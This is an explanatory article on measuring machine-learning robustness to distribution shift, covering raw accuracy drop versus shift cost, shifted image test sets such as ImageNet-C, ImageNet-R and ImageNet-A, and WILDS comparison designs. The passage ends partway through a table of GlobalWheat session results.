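# Measuring robustness to distribution shift: shifted test sets and unshifted comparisons

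## Three accuracy figures and the questions they answer

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples. To build one that names the animal in a photograph, a developer collects photographs, labels each with the correct name, and trains the model by adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. A model can memorise the photographs it was trained on, so the developer holds some back as a test set and scores the model only on those. The share it gets right is its accuracy. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the rule that "anything goes on the training set", while the test set serves only to rank models.

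A model's score on held-out data is a good estimate of its later performance only if the later examples come from the same distribution, meaning that each combination of input and label is as probable as before. Randomly splitting one dataset gives training and test sets with the same distribution. But models are often used on data from a different distribution, as when a hospital buys a model trained on another hospital's patients. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Throughout, P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the different distribution on which someone wants to test or use the model.

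Suppose a model scores 90% on held-out data from P and 75% on Q. The 15-point drop may come from the mismatch, from Q being harder for any model or having worse labels, or from chance. The score on Q alone is not enough to separate these causes, and whether they need separating depends on the question the measurement is meant to answer.

### Kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for the label. The probability of meeting the two together factors in two ways:

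Pr(x, y) = Pr(x) · Pr(y | x) = Pr(y) · Pr(x | y)

Shifts are usually named for the factor that changes. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the drawing looks very different from the training photographs.

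In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change but each class still looks the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the disease produces the same symptoms as before but a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have it. Label shift can change a model's overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each class stays the same. For example, a model that is right about 95% of healthy people and 70% of sick people has an accuracy of 92.5% if 10% of the people tested are sick, but 85% if 40% are.

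*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so the correct label for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives. This is the hardest kind of shift to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary concept shift, because the training data contains no information about it.

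Real shifts tend to mix the three kinds, and unlabelled data from Q are not enough to identify the mixture. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured the effect of assuming the wrong kind, using a model that predicts which customers will leave. One common way to estimate accuracy on new data without labels is to give extra weight to the old labelled examples that resemble the new ones, which assumes covariate shift. The estimates were accurate when the customer population had changed, but substantially worse than a baseline when a data fault had altered the recorded activity of customers who were behaving as before. The accuracy figures below use labelled examples from Q, so they do not require a guess about the kind of shift.

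*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, classifies shifts differently. It treats each dataset as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a labelled source such as a hospital, camera or country. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the distributions of the domains, then P = Σ pᵢDᵢ and Q = Σ qᵢDᵢ, so P and Q differ only in their weights.

In *domain generalization*, the training and test mixtures have no domain in common. For example, a model trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from a different hospital. The usual score is the average over the new domains. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain is also present in training, but in a different proportion. The usual score is the worst one over the domains, because a good average can hide poor results on one of them. In one of the benchmark's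 examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, though it was trained on images from both. The same dataset also has a shift to new domains, because its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from after 2016, according to the Stanford AI Lab's introduction to WILDS.

The two classifications overlap. A new hospital may simultaneously have different scanners (inputs), sicker patients (label frequencies) and its own diagnostic conventions (the relation between inputs and labels).

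### The table and the identity

With two distributions there are two places to train and two places to test.

| | Test on held-out P | Test on held-out Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Train on P** | P to P: unshifted score on P | P to Q: shifted score |
| **Train on Q** | (not needed here) | Q to Q: unshifted score on Q |

Most studies report the top row, which tests the same model on P and on Q. The difference between these two scores, P to P minus P to Q, is the *raw drop*. The right-hand column compares models trained on different data and tested on Q. The difference there, Q to Q minus P to Q, is the *shift cost*. The difference between the two unshifted scores, P to P minus Q to Q, is the *difficulty difference*.

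Writing A for accuracy, and adding and subtracting A(Q to Q), gives

A(P to P) − A(P to Q) = [A(P to P) − A(Q to Q)] + [A(Q to Q) − A(P to Q)]

or, in words, raw drop = difficulty difference + shift cost.

This is arithmetic and holds for any scores, but the interpretation requires the Q-trained model to be comparable with the P-trained one. If the two differ in architecture, training method or number of examples, the shift cost will include the effects of those differences too. The "difficulty" term is also loosely named, because it covers anything that makes Q harder to learn and score well on, including bad labels.

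An invented example shows how much the quantities can differ. A model learns to read handwritten postcodes on ordinary letters (P) and scores 90% on held-out letters. Its owner then tests it on parcels, where people scrawl on uneven surfaces, and on printed forms with a separate box for each character.

| Q | P to P | P to Q | Q to Q | Raw drop | Difficulty difference | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
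| Parcels (harder) | 90 | 70 | 78 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Forms (easier) | 90 | 86 | 95 | 4 | −5 | 9 |

On parcels, the raw drop is two and a half times the accuracy gap between this model and one trained on parcels, because even the model trained on parcels would misread many of them. On forms, the raw drop is only 4 points, less than half the corresponding gap, because forms are so easy that the model's accuracy should have risen. Parcels are much the bigger problem when judged by raw drop, but training on the right data would improve accuracy slightly more on forms.

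Koh and colleagues make the same point with a wheat dataset. Models learn to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and are tested on photographs of North American ones. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. If the North American fields are the crowded ones, even a model trained on North American images would score lower on them than the European model scores on European images, and the raw drop would overestimate the effect of the shift.

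Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, already treated a close relative of the shift cost as the standard measure. They called it the "transfer loss" and defined it as the error of a method trained on one kind of product review and tested on another, minus the error of a baseline trained and tested on the second kind. They used the same simple baseline for every method, so a better method could reduce the loss without being more robust. They also found the difference unsatisfactory across many domains of unequal difficulty, so they added a ratio. For example, two extra points of error double a 2% error rate but raise a 20% rate by only a tenth.

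### How often the two drops disagree

In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same identity, calling its terms source drop, target drop and in-domain difference. They measured these terms across 21 language models, seven tasks and more than 14,000 shifts. Among models that they trained on each domain's own examples, the difficulty difference accounted for at least 75% of the variance in the raw drop in five of the seven tasks. Part of that is automatic, since the raw drop includes the difficulty difference, but figures that high leave little room for the shift cost to vary. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large raw drop often reflects a move to a harder domain.

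Two hospital studies provide examples small enough to check by hand. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, trained models at Dutch hospitals to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Both teams scored models by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. AUC is given here as a percentage, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Each difference in the table is one published score minus another.

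| P, then Q | P to P | P to Q | Q to Q | Raw drop | Difficulty difference | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC, then Maasstad | 76.5 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Maasstad, then Amsterdam UMC | 70.9 | 69.7 | 76.5 | 1.2 | −5.6 | 6.8 |
| NIH, then Mount Sinai | 75.0 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 5.5 | −5.2 | 10.7 |
| Mount Sinai, then NIH | 80.2 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

The Maasstad model transferred worse than the Amsterdam model when each was compared with a model trained at the hospital where it was tested, even though its raw drop was smaller. Maasstad performs no cardiac surgery, and Dam and colleagues found that the largest losses came from cardiac patients. Among Amsterdam's other patients, the Maasstad model was only 1.2 points behind the local one.

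The numbers in the table are rough. The 1.7 points in the top row have a standard deviation of 1.5 across repeated splits of the data. The training sets also differed in size, and different text-reading programs labelled the two X-ray collections, so the 5.2 points of "difficulty" may partly reflect differences in labelling.

Within each pair of hospitals, the raw drop averaged over both directions equals the average shift cost (4.25 points for the Dutch pair and 7.0 for the American pair). The two averages must be equal because swapping P and Q reverses the sign of the difficulty difference, so it cancels. A study that uses every domain for both training and testing can therefore average either quantity and get the same result. The choice matters when researchers study a single shift or pick test sets because they are hard, since the difficulty differences then have the same sign and don't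 cancel.

The shift cost can be zero or negative. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary mathematics problems and tested on graduate ones. It can solve the warm-up problems in the graduate set, while a model trained only on that set might never have learned the basics. Dive into Deep Learning describes the opposite extreme, in which all the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped. Q is then exactly as hard as P, so the difficulty difference is zero and the entire drop in accuracy is shift cost.

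### Matching the figure to the question

The P-to-Q score is enough for deciding whether to use an unmodified model on Q, because it measures how well the model does there. If a ward at Maasstad needs an AUC of 75, the Amsterdam model is unsuitable because it scores 69.2 there, regardless of its score in Amsterdam or the reason for the drop.

The raw drop is the right figure for a buyer who has only the developer's own test result and wants to know how far it misleads. Difficulty belongs in that figure. A hospital that expected 76.5 and got 69.2 is 7.3 points short, and it is no consolation that a local model would have struggled too. (Ranking several models by raw drop is riskier when they start from different accuracies, and researchers then often turn to effective robustness, the accuracy on Q beyond what a trend across models predicts from accuracy on P.)

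The shift cost helps in deciding whether to collect data from Q and train on them. Measuring it usually takes more labelled data than measuring the other two figures, because a fair Q-trained model needs about as many labelled examples as the P-trained one had. In practice, researchers often use a substitute. A hospital manager may prefer a less even comparison, between the imported model and whatever the hospital could train on the records it has. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, made such comparisons between a Dresden hospital and a large intensive-care database. Locally trained models generally did better when there were enough local data, but the imported model could be the better choice when there were very few or none.

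Training on local data sometimes gains nothing. In *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer*, Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López (2026) tested a published model that predicts which tumours will disappear after treatment given before surgery. Its developers had reported an AUC of 78 in their own validation cohort, but it scored 62 at a Spanish hospital. Refitting the same six predictors to local patients gave 60 after correction for overfitting. Clinical statisticians use such a refit, described in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, as a benchmark to distinguish the effect of wrong coefficients from that of a different mix of patients. Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López conclude that the predictors carry too little information. The refit used only 348 patients, so a larger local cohort might do somewhat better, but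 the lack of improvement is a good reason to look for new predictors before collecting more of the same records. It does not justify using the original model, whose AUC of 62 is still poor.

Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, or the shift cost if only one is possible. That is sound advice for a researcher who wants to know how the mismatch itself affects a model, but it would not suit the buyer with the developer's brochure or the ward that needs an accuracy of 75. None of the three figures is right for every purpose.

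## Choosing a shifted test set and what its score alone shows

Scoring a model on shifted data requires a shifted distribution, Q. For image classifiers, the unshifted distribution, P, is usually ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly use four methods to make shifted test sets for models trained on ImageNet or similar data.

| Method | Examples | What stays fixed | What changes |
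|---|---|---|---|
| Alter existing test images | ImageNet-C | Objects, composition and labels | Pixels |
| Gather new images | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet | Class names | Style or setting, and whatever else differs in the new source |
| Keep images that a chosen model got wrong | ImageNet-A | Class names; the images are still ordinary photographs | Difficulty, especially for that model |
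| Hold out whole domains or later years | WILDS | The task | Everything that differs between the domains |

The less a method holds fixed, the more possible explanations there are for a drop.

### Altering existing images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. Every damaged image has the same label as the clean image it was made from, so a drop in accuracy between the two sets cannot come from a different choice of objects. The drop can still come from the damaged images being harder to recognize, because heavy fog hides an object from any model, including one trained on foggy images.

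Some kinds of damage do more harm than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Write E for error rate, f for the model, c for the kind of damage (the "corruption") and s for its strength. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

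Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

mCE is a rescaled shifted score, and relative mCE is a rescaled raw drop. The two can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In an invented example, AlexNet's error rises from 44% on clean images to an average of 80% in fog.

| Model | Clean error | Error in fog | Rise | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
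| First | 24 | 62 | 38 | 62/80 = 77.5% | 38/36 = 105.6% |
| Second | 36 | 68 | 32 | 68/80 = 85.0% | 32/36 = 88.9% |

The first model makes fewer mistakes in fog, though it loses more accuracy there. Anyone who needs to classify foggy images should choose it.

The same thing happened with real models. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%, so it beats AlexNet on damaged images but loses slightly more accuracy going from clean images to damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that architectures had become more accurate without becoming much more robust. Relative mCE should always be reported with the error rates, because a model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and damaged images and so has a relative mCE of zero.

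Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied the method to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Their benchmark has 133 settings: 42 kinds of alteration at three strengths, plus seven on-or-off changes such as turning the image upside down. On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, the nine models in the main comparison scored 85–91% with clean images, and the worst setting lowered each model's accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions that require more reasoning, the worst setting lowered accuracy by only 6 to 15 points.

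A model that hardly uses the images has little accuracy to lose when they get worse, so the smaller drops on MMMU-Pro do not mean the models' vision is more robust there. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images altogether, Molmo2-8B lost 48.4 points on MMBench but only 7.4 on MMMU-Pro. Its worst drops with degraded images, 33.9 and 5.6 points, were therefore 70% and 76% of what the images had contributed.

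### Gathering new images

ImageNet's collectors asked for photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made ImageNet-R from the kinds of images ImageNet had excluded. They searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", and paid crowd workers to pick out the images that showed the right object. Graduate students then checked the results, leaving 30,000 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes.

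To build ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, 2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names. They cleaned the results by hand and kept 50 images per class. When fewer than 50 were left, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies, which add less information than new drawings. ImageNet-R reuses the sketches but leaves out the mirrored duplicates and a "pirate ship" class that contained the wrong images.

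Test images from a new source usually differ from the original ones in more than the property the test set is named for. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of computer-generated shifts, points out that the images in ImageNet-R differ from photographs in shape and perspective as well as artistic style. A poor score on ImageNet-R therefore does not prove that artistic style caused the errors.

Barbu and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, controlled more of what changed. In most photo collections, the background helps identify the object, as a green pasture does for a cow. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Recognition models performed 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, then ran several models on the object alone instead of the whole scene. This improved performance by about 10%, so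 the rest of the scene explains part of the drop, but performance remained well below that on ImageNet.

ObjectNet has no training set. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes ObjectNet's creators as arguing that collecting test images separately helps to avoid hidden correlations with the training images. But without a training set, there is no ready-made way to get a Q-to-Q score, so the raw drop cannot be split into the part due to difficulty and the part due to the shift.

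### Keeping the images that a model got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a photograph if the models classified any of ten crops correctly, or if either model gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the model filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 entered the final set.

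*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on the same classes of ImageNet. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate expected from guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

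The filter produces this bend by removing every photograph that ResNet-50 can classify correctly. A weaker model can classify almost none of the rest. Stronger models can classify some of them, and a modest improvement over ResNet-50 lets a model classify many more.

This makes a raw drop hard to interpret. Below the bend, accuracy on the shifted set is near zero, so the drop roughly equals the model's ImageNet accuracy and grows as models improve. Above the bend, it shrinks quickly. The drop also depends on which model was used for filtering. Suppose two models each classify 750 of 1,000 photographs correctly. They both misclassify 150, and each misclassifies another 100 that the other gets right. Filtering against the first model leaves the 250 photographs it misclassified, on which it scores 0% and the second scores 40%. Their raw drops are 75 and 35 points, although the models are equally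 accurate on the original photographs. Filtering against the second would swap the two drops.

A filtered set can also become easy soon after its release. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a filtered test of everyday reasoning about text. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that came close to measuring how much distribution shift lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A. They took a ResNet-50 that scored 2.2% on the set and trained it further on 80% of the images, but it scored below 2% on the rest. This suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the low score, though the extra training used only about 30 images per class, which may be too few to help.

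### Holding out domains or years

WILDS tests models on hospitals, cameras or years held out from training. These differ from the training data in many ways at once, so the resulting drop in performance is realistic but does not show which differences caused it.

When a dataset has detailed enough records, researchers can change one thing at a time. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues did this with Google Street View images of shop fronts, which a model has to sort into 20 types of business. They trained on 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera, then made four test sets that each differ from the training images in one way. ResNet-50's error was 27.2% on unshifted images, between 27.7% and 28.6% for earlier years or the older camera, and 56.7% for France. With a single test set of old French photographs, they would have seen a large drop in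 accuracy but not that nearly all of it came from the change of country.

French shop fronts might still be harder to classify than North American ones. Testing a model trained on French images would show whether they are, and held-out domains often contain enough labelled data to train one.

### Checks before using a shifted set

The P score and the Q score should cover the same classes. ResNet-50's error on ImageNet is 23.9% over all 1,000 classes but only 7.9% over the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, which were chosen to avoid fine distinctions such as Norwich versus Norfolk terriers. Its error on ImageNet-R is 63.9%. The raw drop is therefore 56 points, but using the ImageNet error for all 1,000 classes would make it look like 40. Each class should also make up the same share of both sets. Taori and colleagues resampled ImageNet to match the class frequencies of ImageNet-A.

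The labels of both the original and the shifted test set need checking. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images fit more than one class, and 3.8% contained no object from any ImageNet class. The new labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for conventionally trained classifiers but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models. If the shifted test set has clean labels, a multimodal model's raw drop from the original ImageNet is therefore 5 to 6 points too small. Conventional classifiers may gain less because they learned ImageNet's labelling habits.

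People should be able to do the task in a shifted test set. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, so unreadable pictures alone don't explain low scores on it. For robots, the equivalent check is whether the changed task is still physically possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that alters simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, went through six rounds of human review. The reviewers watched more than 82 hours of video and removed combinations that made no sense or that the robot could not carry out.

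A shifted set should also include more than one strength of shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes tests of small networks on handwritten digits with ten levels of added noise. The models that were most accurate at one noise level lost, on average, more than 10% of their accuracy when the noise became slightly stronger. Testing only the strongest shift is not enough, because training on heavily rotated digits sometimes reduced accuracy on slightly rotated ones.

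An average over corruption strengths, such as mCE, can hide changes in how models rank from one strength to another. *CNS-Bench* reports that the ranking of models changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. Strengths also aren't comparable between kinds of corruption. In Saxena and colleagues' tests on MMBench, mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6. It is better to plot accuracy against strength separately for each kind of corruption.

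### When the shifted score is enough

The shifted score is enough to choose between finished models when Q resembles the intended use. For example, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It uses 22 kinds of change made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. The changes made while the robot was working reduced success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies, with drops calculated before rounding.

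| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Changes before the start | Drop | Changes during the task | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 25.1 | 35.3 | 28.4 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 26.6 | 73.8 | 19.5 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 70.1 | 27.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 76.9 | 20.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 29.7 | 81.8 | 16.7 |

Of the 17 policies, π0 has the smallest drop from changes made before the task starts, but its success rate under those changes is the second lowest. Its drop is small because its success rate on unchanged tasks was already low. Scores on unchanged tasks are no better a guide to success under change, since FastWAM scores higher than π0.5 on them but lower under both kinds of change.

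The shifted score still has to come from the kind of shift the user expects. Of the 17, MolmoAct2 has the highest average success rate when the changes come before the task starts, and LingBot-VA has the highest when they come during the task. These averages combine individual changes with very different results. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where it had to put an object had moved beforehand, but only 29.2% when it moved partway through. A factory should therefore give most weight to the changes it expects. The same applies to mCE, which counts all 15 corruptions equally even if a user's camera is often exposed to fog and never to frost.

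### When the shifted score misleads

The shifted score alone is a poor basis for claiming that a training method adds robustness. Taori and colleagues compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted test set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but that may be only because it is a better classifier in general. They found this was often true of methods whose inventors had reported gains in robustness.

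The raw drop can mislead in the other direction, as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues' error rates for three versions of ResNet-50 show.

| Training | Error on ImageNet, same 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes computed to fool the model. It gave the smallest drop of the three but made the model worse on both test sets. DeepAugment and AugMix add distorted copies of the training images. They cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left the error on ordinary images almost unchanged, so the gain cannot come from better classification in general. The architecture is also the same, which makes this the easiest kind of result to interpret.

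A high shifted score can also mean that the training data already included something like Q. Training first on about a billion Instagram images cut one larger model's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains a lot of artwork, and Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was still a shift for that model. This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who wants to classify cartoons, but it makes the result weak evidence that the model handles unfamiliar images well.

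### Artificial changes as a substitute for natural ones

Altering images takes much less work than collecting new ones, but evidence from 2020 suggests that robustness to artificial changes is a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts, meaning those in unedited data. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and compared their effective robustness, a measure that removes the advantage of being more accurate overall. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

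Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disagreed that year. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. Training on distorted images also improved results on ImageNet-R (see the table above), but the error on French shop fronts stayed between 55% and 59%.

The two sets of results are compatible. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and training on distorted images may make a model rely less on texture, which artists also change, but nothing in ImageNet-C resembles a foreign street. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that a particular artificial change might predict a particular natural one, even though the average over many artificial changes did not.

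More recent work also finds that how well scores on artificial corruptions match scores on real ones depends on the kind of shift. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, comparing scores on artificially damaged images with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.76 for the average over all corruptions and 0.87 for snow, but 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

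Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is generally a reliable substitute for real shifts. That conclusion is too strong, because they correlated raw scores, and models that are better overall will tend to do well on both kinds of test set. Their results support using artificial damage to shortlist models, though hardly for fog or night driving, but don't show whether a gain in robustness to artificial damage carries over to real shifts.

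A more recent result on adversarial attacks is consistent with the earlier pessimism. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models. Some were versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that had been given extra training against such attacks. These versions averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult, unaltered photographs. Standard CLIP scored higher, although the paper describes the accuracy of the specially trained versions on ordinary ImageNet as comparable. The extra training had made the models harder to fool with computed pixel changes but worse at recognising the ImageNet-A photographs.

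## Building the unshifted comparison: five designs from WILDS

The raw drop compares scores on two test sets, so it combines the effect of the shift with the difference in difficulty between the sets. To isolate the effect of the shift, WILDS (Koh et al.) recommends testing on Q both times and changing only the training data.

That takes labelled training data from Q, but most datasets have far more from P. Koh and colleagues therefore use Q for both tests where they can and use other comparisons where they can't. They describe five designs.

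| Design | Where the unshifted score comes from | Data needed | What it holds fixed | Likely bias as a measure of shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train on Q, test on held-out Q | As many labelled Q examples for training as the P-trained model had, plus a Q test set | Test data, and training-set size if matched | Too small if the Q training set is smaller |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on P and Q together, test on held-out Q | Enough labelled Q examples to divide between training and testing | Test data, and training-set size if Q examples replace P examples | Usually too small, because only part of the training data comes from Q |
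| Train-to-train | Train on P, test on held-out P | Held-out P examples | The model | Too large if Q is harder than P, too small if it is easier |
| Average against worst group | Average over all groups in the test data | Group labels for the test data | The model | Usually too large, because some group always comes last |
| Random split | Pool P and Q, shuffle, then train and test | The existing data | Training-set size | Either direction, because the test examples differ |

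None of the ten WILDS datasets uses test-to-test, because none has enough Q data to match its P training set. Mixed-to-test needs less Q data. The researcher typically splits the Q test set in two, puts one half into the training set in place of an equal number of P examples, and trains a new model. The researcher then scores both this model and the original P-trained one on the other half.

A mixed-to-test comparison also shows whether one model can do well on both P and Q. If training finds no such model, a training method designed for robustness is unlikely to close the gap, and closing it may require a different kind of model or more informative inputs.

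### When train-to-train is fair

The train-to-train difference is the raw drop in performance, which equals the drop caused by the shift when P and Q are equally difficult. One way to make them equally difficult is to divide many domains between them at random.

Koh and colleagues did this with iWildCam, where a model has to name the species in photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. They put 243 randomly chosen cameras in the training set and 48 others in the test set. The held-out P photographs come from the training cameras but from different days. The metric is macro F1. For each species, such as the ocelot, F1 combines the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are right with the share of ocelots it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. It fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the new ones.

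In Py150, a similar case, the model completes Python code, and the shift is to new GitHub repositories. Its accuracy on the names of classes and methods, which programmers most often want completed, fell from 75.4% to 67.9%. The model had already been trained on some repositories at an earlier stage, so Koh and colleagues put all of those in the training set and took the held-out P files only from the others. Both test sets are therefore still random draws from the same pool.

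Random assignment makes two sets equally difficult on average over many draws, but any one draw can be uneven. WILDS has a third group of domains, meant for tuning, that allows a rough check. On Py150, the model scored 68.0% on this third group of repositories and 67.9% on the test repositories. On iWildCam, it scored 37.4 on 32 tuning cameras and 31.0 on the 48 test cameras. Plain accuracy went the other way, at 62.7% and 71.6%. (Tuning on a group of cameras favours that group slightly, but that would not explain the reversal.)

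Much of the unevenness probably comes from what the cameras photographed. Macro F1 averages only over the species present in a test set, and the proportion of empty frames, which are easy to classify, varies from camera to camera. The 7.5-point drop on Py150 therefore looks like a good estimate of the shift's effect, while the 16-point drop on iWildCam could be off by several points. Koh and colleagues still expect a substantial gap in a test-to-test comparison, but suggest that someone run one.

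### Five datasets scored both ways

For five datasets, Koh and colleagues report both a train-to-train and a mixed-to-test comparison.

| Dataset and metric | P to P | P to Q | Raw drop | Mixed to Q | P to Q, same test data | Mixed-to-test gap | Share of mixture from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat, detection accuracy | 77.1 | 51.2 | 25.9 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | About 24% |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 42% |
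| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | 82.9 | 71.0 | 11.9 | About 2% |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 50%, from 2013–2018 |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | About 20% |

The P-to-Q scores for GlobalWheat and Camelyon17 change slightly between designs because the mixed-to-test comparison uses some of the Q test data for training.

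**GlobalWheat.** The wheat model, trained on European fields, draws a box around each head it finds. The test set covers Australia as well as North America. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The accuracy for an image is

correct boxes / (correct boxes + missed wheat heads + false boxes)

and the final score averages first over the images in a session, meaning one place, date and camera, and then over sessions.

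The raw drop is nearly twice the mixed-to-test gap. A model trained on some photographs from the new fields still scored 63.3% there, while the European model scored 77.1% in Europe. Koh and colleagues conclude from their mixed-to-test results overall that harder test sets do not explain the lower shifted scores. That conclusion is too strong for wheat, where the test set's difficulty seems to account for up to half of the raw drop.

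Results for individual sessions show how badly the raw drop can rank them.

| Session | Mixed to Q | P to Q | Mixed-to-test gap | Drop from 77.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa, US, March 2020 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 | 61.1 |
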